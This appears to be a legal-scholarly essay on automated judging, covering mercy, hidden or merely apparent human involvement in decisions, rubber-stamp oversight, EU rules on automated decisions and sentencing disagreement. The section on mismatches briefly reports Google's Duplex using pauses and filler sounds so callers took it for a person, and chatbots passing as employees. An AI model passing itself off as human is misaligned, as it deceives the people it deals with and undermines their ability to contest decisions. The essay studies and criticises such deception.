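Human judges avoid this problem partly by being inconsistent, which is not clearly a good thing. If no rule governs leniency, judges may be more lenient toward people who remind them of themselves. Brennan-Marquez's work with Simon-Kerr on demeanor gives grounds for this worry. According to *Mercy in Context*, defenders of mercy reply that refusing to hear such pleas is unjust because it excludes morally important facts that the criminal law has ignored. That is a good reason to consider the medal, but if justice requires a judge to consider it, a machine could consider it too.

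### Merciful judges and merciful judgments

In *Chief Justice Robots*, a draft from January 2019, Volokh proposes to settle such questions by results alone. A computer would decide the same cases as perhaps ten average judges, and a panel of experts would rate the decisions without knowing which were the computer's. If the computer did at least as well as the average judge, it would be good enough for the job. Volokh would normally ask the panel which opinions are most persuasive, but the panel could also consider which are wisest and most compassionate.

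Volokh accepts that people might never call a machine compassionate or merciful. But if they want compassionate judgments more than compassionate judges, a machine that wins the contest can provide them. This is a serious challenge to Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, since a prisoner whom a machine releases ten years early gains the same ten years as he would from a human judge. The contest is an incomplete test of mercy, however. Experts who compared opinions on a few cases might admire the machine's leniency toward a decorated veteran without noticing that it treated every decorated veteran the same way. They would need to see hundreds of its decisions to tell whether it was applying a rule.

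Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could answer that mercy is something one person grants another, so a machine's lighter sentence is not mercy. This reading would also reconcile the sequel with a footnote in the 2019 article, where they doubted that any ability is beyond machines just because it feels human. A machine might have every ability of a merciful judge and still not be in a position to show mercy, because it could never have needed mercy itself.

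But if machines can't show mercy because they aren't vulnerable, then a robot that could be a defendant could also show mercy. The 2019 article allows for such robots, so mercy would be impossible to automate only while machines had nothing to lose, and the claim that it is impossible "even in principle" would be too strong.

UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the lecture Brennan-Marquez gave in February 2026 to mark his chair, gives a more cautious version of the argument, in which machines may help to produce more consistent or just outcomes, but the merciful part of judgment will be "far harder to automate". This wording may be the law school's, so it is not firm evidence that he has changed his mind. He has kept working on the question. *Brennan-Marquez CV* (2025) lists a 2025 book chapter, "Mercy and Automation", and a work in progress, "Merciless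 Machines". The cautious version is easier to defend because it depends only on the conflict between mercy and consistent rules, not on what machines can never become.

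## Hidden human involvement and disputed goals in automated decisions

People who value human judgment need to know when they are getting it. A defendant who wants a person to decide the case, whether for role-reversibility or mercy, gains nothing from an official who only seems to decide it. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez and colleagues therefore ask separately whether a human in a decision-making system has meaningful influence over particular cases and whether a human appears to. They point out that the law sometimes protects appearances for their own sake. For example, a judge who seems partial must withdraw from a case, even if he or she is impartial.

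### Four combinations

The two answers combine in four ways. The names and examples in this table come from the paper.

| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging technology | Skeuomorphic humanity: a motor vehicle clerk announces a decision but has no power to change it |
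| **No human appears to be in the loop** | Faux automation: a delivery robot seems to steer itself, but remote workers direct it | Full automation: a lottery decides who bears a heavy burden |

In design, a skeuomorph is a feature that designers keep after it has lost its function, such as the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. In skeuomorphic humanity, the feature without a function is a human or something that resembles one. It may be a chatbot that customers take for an employee, or a real employee, such as a clerk at Connecticut's motor vehicle department who cannot register a car because the owner's proof of insurance is on a phone and not on paper. The clerk may sympathize but has no authority to make an exception. Connecticut later began to accept digital cards, which Brennan-Marquez and his coauthors say made the system more forgiving without making it more human.

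The clerk is an odd example for a paper about automation, since a written rule decides the outcome and the office can apply it without a computer, but the example shows that the problem is older than AI.

The Kiwibot, a delivery robot, carried food around the University of California, Berkeley. Workers in Colombia sent it directions every five to ten seconds, so the company didn't have to pay for better sensors. Theranos, a blood-testing company, was far more deceptive. It claimed its machines could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood, while its technicians secretly ran the tests on competitors' equipment.

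Some systems lead people both to mistake a machine for a human and to mistake a human for a machine. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that telephoned businesses to make bookings and used pauses and "mm-hmm"s so that whoever answered would take it for a person, as some businesses did. Google later admitted that humans started about 25 percent of the calls and stepped into about 15 percent of the others, so some users who thought a machine was making their call had a human making it.

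The authors exclude programmers and product designers because including them would empty the right-hand column of the table. They accept that design work matters, but they focus on what happens between a system and the person whose case it decides. That person can plead with a clerk, but not with a programmer who finished work before the case arose.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues expect both mismatches to be common because companies and government agencies gain from them. Some people dislike dealing with a machine, so a fully automated system is easier to sell if a person appears to be involved. Where full automation is still too hard, a company can sell the promise of it and have people do the work in the meantime. The incentive to use hidden workers has weakened for some tasks since 2019. For example, the expense app Expensify paid people to transcribe receipts that its users thought a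 machine was reading, but AI models can now read most receipts unaided. Advances in AI have also made it much easier to pass off a machine as a person.

### What people lose when they are misled

Confusion about who is deciding makes it harder for people to contest a decision. The car owner may plead with the clerk for an hour, because a human listener suggests that pleading could work. Faux automation misdirects complaints. If a human reviewer wrongly removes a social media post and the user believes software did it, the user will blame automation, even though more automation might be the remedy.

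The authors add that being misled can alienate people and injure their dignity. Expensify's users were dismayed to learn that strangers had read their receipts. The injury is less clear when people never find out they were misled. A car owner who never learns that the clerk was powerless may not feel insulted, but has still lost the hour and perhaps the chance to complain to someone who could change the rule.

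The public suffers a different harm, because it cannot properly decide whether it wants a task automated. Voters will not debate whether machines should decide benefit claims if they believe officials decide them. Hiding workers makes automation look more capable than it is and leaves them out of debates about their own conditions. The paper cites an estimate that people doing small tasks through Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform earned about $2 an hour on average.

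Brennan-Marquez and colleagues support these claims with examples, but do not measure how often people are fooled or what people would choose if they knew the truth. They also do not want to end every mismatch, since a robot that cares for ill or elderly people might comfort them more if it seemed human, even permanently. They struggle to think of a good use for faux automation and offer only loose analogies, such as a firing squad in which nobody knows who fired the fatal shot. Even a useful deception is a problem for democratic oversight, because people cannot weigh its benefits against its drawbacks unless they know about it.

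### The official who nearly always agrees

Suppose an official reviews a machine's recommendations on benefit claims and approves 98% of them. The European guidance against token involvement would rule out an official who merely rubber-stamps the recommendations. The approval rate alone does not show whether this official does so, because a careful official with a very accurate machine might also approve 98%. The agency could find out by adding some wrong recommendations, much as airport security services add images of weapons to X-ray scans to check that screeners are paying attention. If the official approves those too, the system is an example of skeuomorphic humanity.

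Even so, the official differs from the clerk, who has no power to help anyone. An applicant who persuades the official to open the file may still win. The human is then in the loop only for the few who complain.

Officials also differ in how closely they follow machines' recommendations. In Virginia, software scored offenders' risk of committing further crimes and recommended alternatives to prison for those at low risk. A study of more than 50,000 convictions there found that the recommendations raised low-risk offenders' chances of avoiding incarceration by 16 percent for drug crimes and 11 percent for fraud (Tulane University, 2024). The judges still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. In another study, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a researcher interviewed 23 judges and other court officials about a similar tool and found that judges routinely ignored it.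 Some did not know their courts were supposed to be using it. A defendant who knew only that the court had such a tool could not tell how much it affected the judge's decision.

### European rules on automation and oversight

The guidance interprets Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee turn down nearly everyone with a low score.

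The European Commission has proposed moving away from the general ban on automated decisions and making them easier. The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, seemed to drop this change in an early draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council settled its position in October 2026, but negotiations on the final text were still to come, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing Article 22 applies until the EU adopts a new one.

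The EU's AI Act deals with appearances more directly, by requiring companies to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. It would cover an assistant like the original Duplex, but not the powerless clerk, who is human, or the Kiwibot, where the human involvement is hidden.

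The act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Their makers must enable people to override them and avoid trusting them too much, and organizations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems. These include systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains.

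Even a competent person with authority over an automated system may not be enough to correct its weaknesses. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) warns of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a person to make up for a machine's weakness and expect the combination to have the strengths of both. But combining them creates new problems. Someone who watches a machine that is almost always right may lose concentration and practice, and then have only seconds to react when it fails.

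Policymakers also need to decide what role the person should serve. Crootof and colleagues list many possibilities, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. These roles can conflict, because an official who has to clear 200 claims a day cannot also slow the process down. The official who approves 98 of every 100 claims may be useless at correcting errors but good at explaining results to applicants. That would be acceptable if the agency did not also present the official as a check on the machine.

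Crootof and colleagues cite the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid. They recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system, using railroads and nuclear reactors as models. Regulators would examine the equipment's design, its operators' limits and the organization around them. This would require more of regulators than asking whether a human is in the loop, but it would specify what "meaningful" means for each job.

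### When people disagree about the goal

An overseer can correct a machine's mistakes only if it is clear what counts as a mistake. Everyone wanted the pneumonia patients in Caruana's study to survive, so a system that rated asthma patients as low-risk was plainly wrong. People agree less about the purpose of a prison sentence.

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making When Humans Disagree About Ends*, Brennan-Marquez and Chiao (2021) argue that when even experts disagree about the goal of a decision, their disagreement is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to give the decision to a machine.

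Their argument starts from a distinction between certainty and determinacy. Whether a burglar will commit another crime within two years is uncertain, but the question has a definite answer, and better data may help to predict it. How long the burglar should spend in prison can remain disputed even when everyone knows all the facts, because one judge may want to give offenders what they deserve, another to protect the public and a third to reform the offender.

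Suppose, to use invented numbers, that these judges would give the same burglar six, four and two years respectively, and that the court assigns cases to them at random. The average sentence is four years, but each defendant has a one-in-three chance of each result. A prosecutor who handles hundreds of burglaries knows the judges' habits and sees the luck even out, but a defendant may be in court only once. Brennan-Marquez and Chiao consider this randomness intolerable for such a defendant. A machine that combined the three judges' views might impose four years every time, which would leave the average unchanged but let the defendant know what to expect.

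This argument appeals to fairness, as Brennan-Marquez's arguments for human judges do, but it favors machine decisions. It is also in tension with his defense of mercy, which depends on judges' freedom to depart from the usual sentence. He can hold both views because he and Chiao claim only that predictability should count alongside the other advantages and drawbacks of machine decisions.

But greater consistency is not always an improvement. In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, Ryberg raises this problem for people who think punishment should be proportionate to the crime. If two years is the proportionate sentence in the example, the human judges give it to one burglar in three and the machine gives it to none.

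Chiao has argued elsewhere that people should compare sentencing algorithms with existing courts rather than with an ideal that no court meets. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in the same book, replies that nobody can call a change an improvement without knowing the ideal. Predictability partly answers this objection, because all three judges could value it whatever they think punishment is for. But they might disagree about how much of their own goal to give up for it. A legislature could also make sentences predictable without a machine, by setting a four-year sentence for every such burglary.

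The machine adds a way to combine the judges' views without declaring one of them correct, but someone has to choose how to combine them. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, objects that building a machine usually fixes its objectives and can shut out uncertainty about values. A human judge can stay unsure what punishment is for, and can change their mind after hearing a case.

The choice of data also affects the sentence. If the six-year judge had heard 80% of the past burglary cases and the other two judges 10% each, a machine that averaged those sentences would impose 5.4 years instead of four. Under the scheme in *Strange Loops*, a sentencing machine could count as fully automated in both appearance and reality, even though its designers had settled the dispute about punishment for every future defendant. Voters deciding whether to accept the machine would need to know how its designers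 had weighed the judges' views and whether a human could change the sentence.
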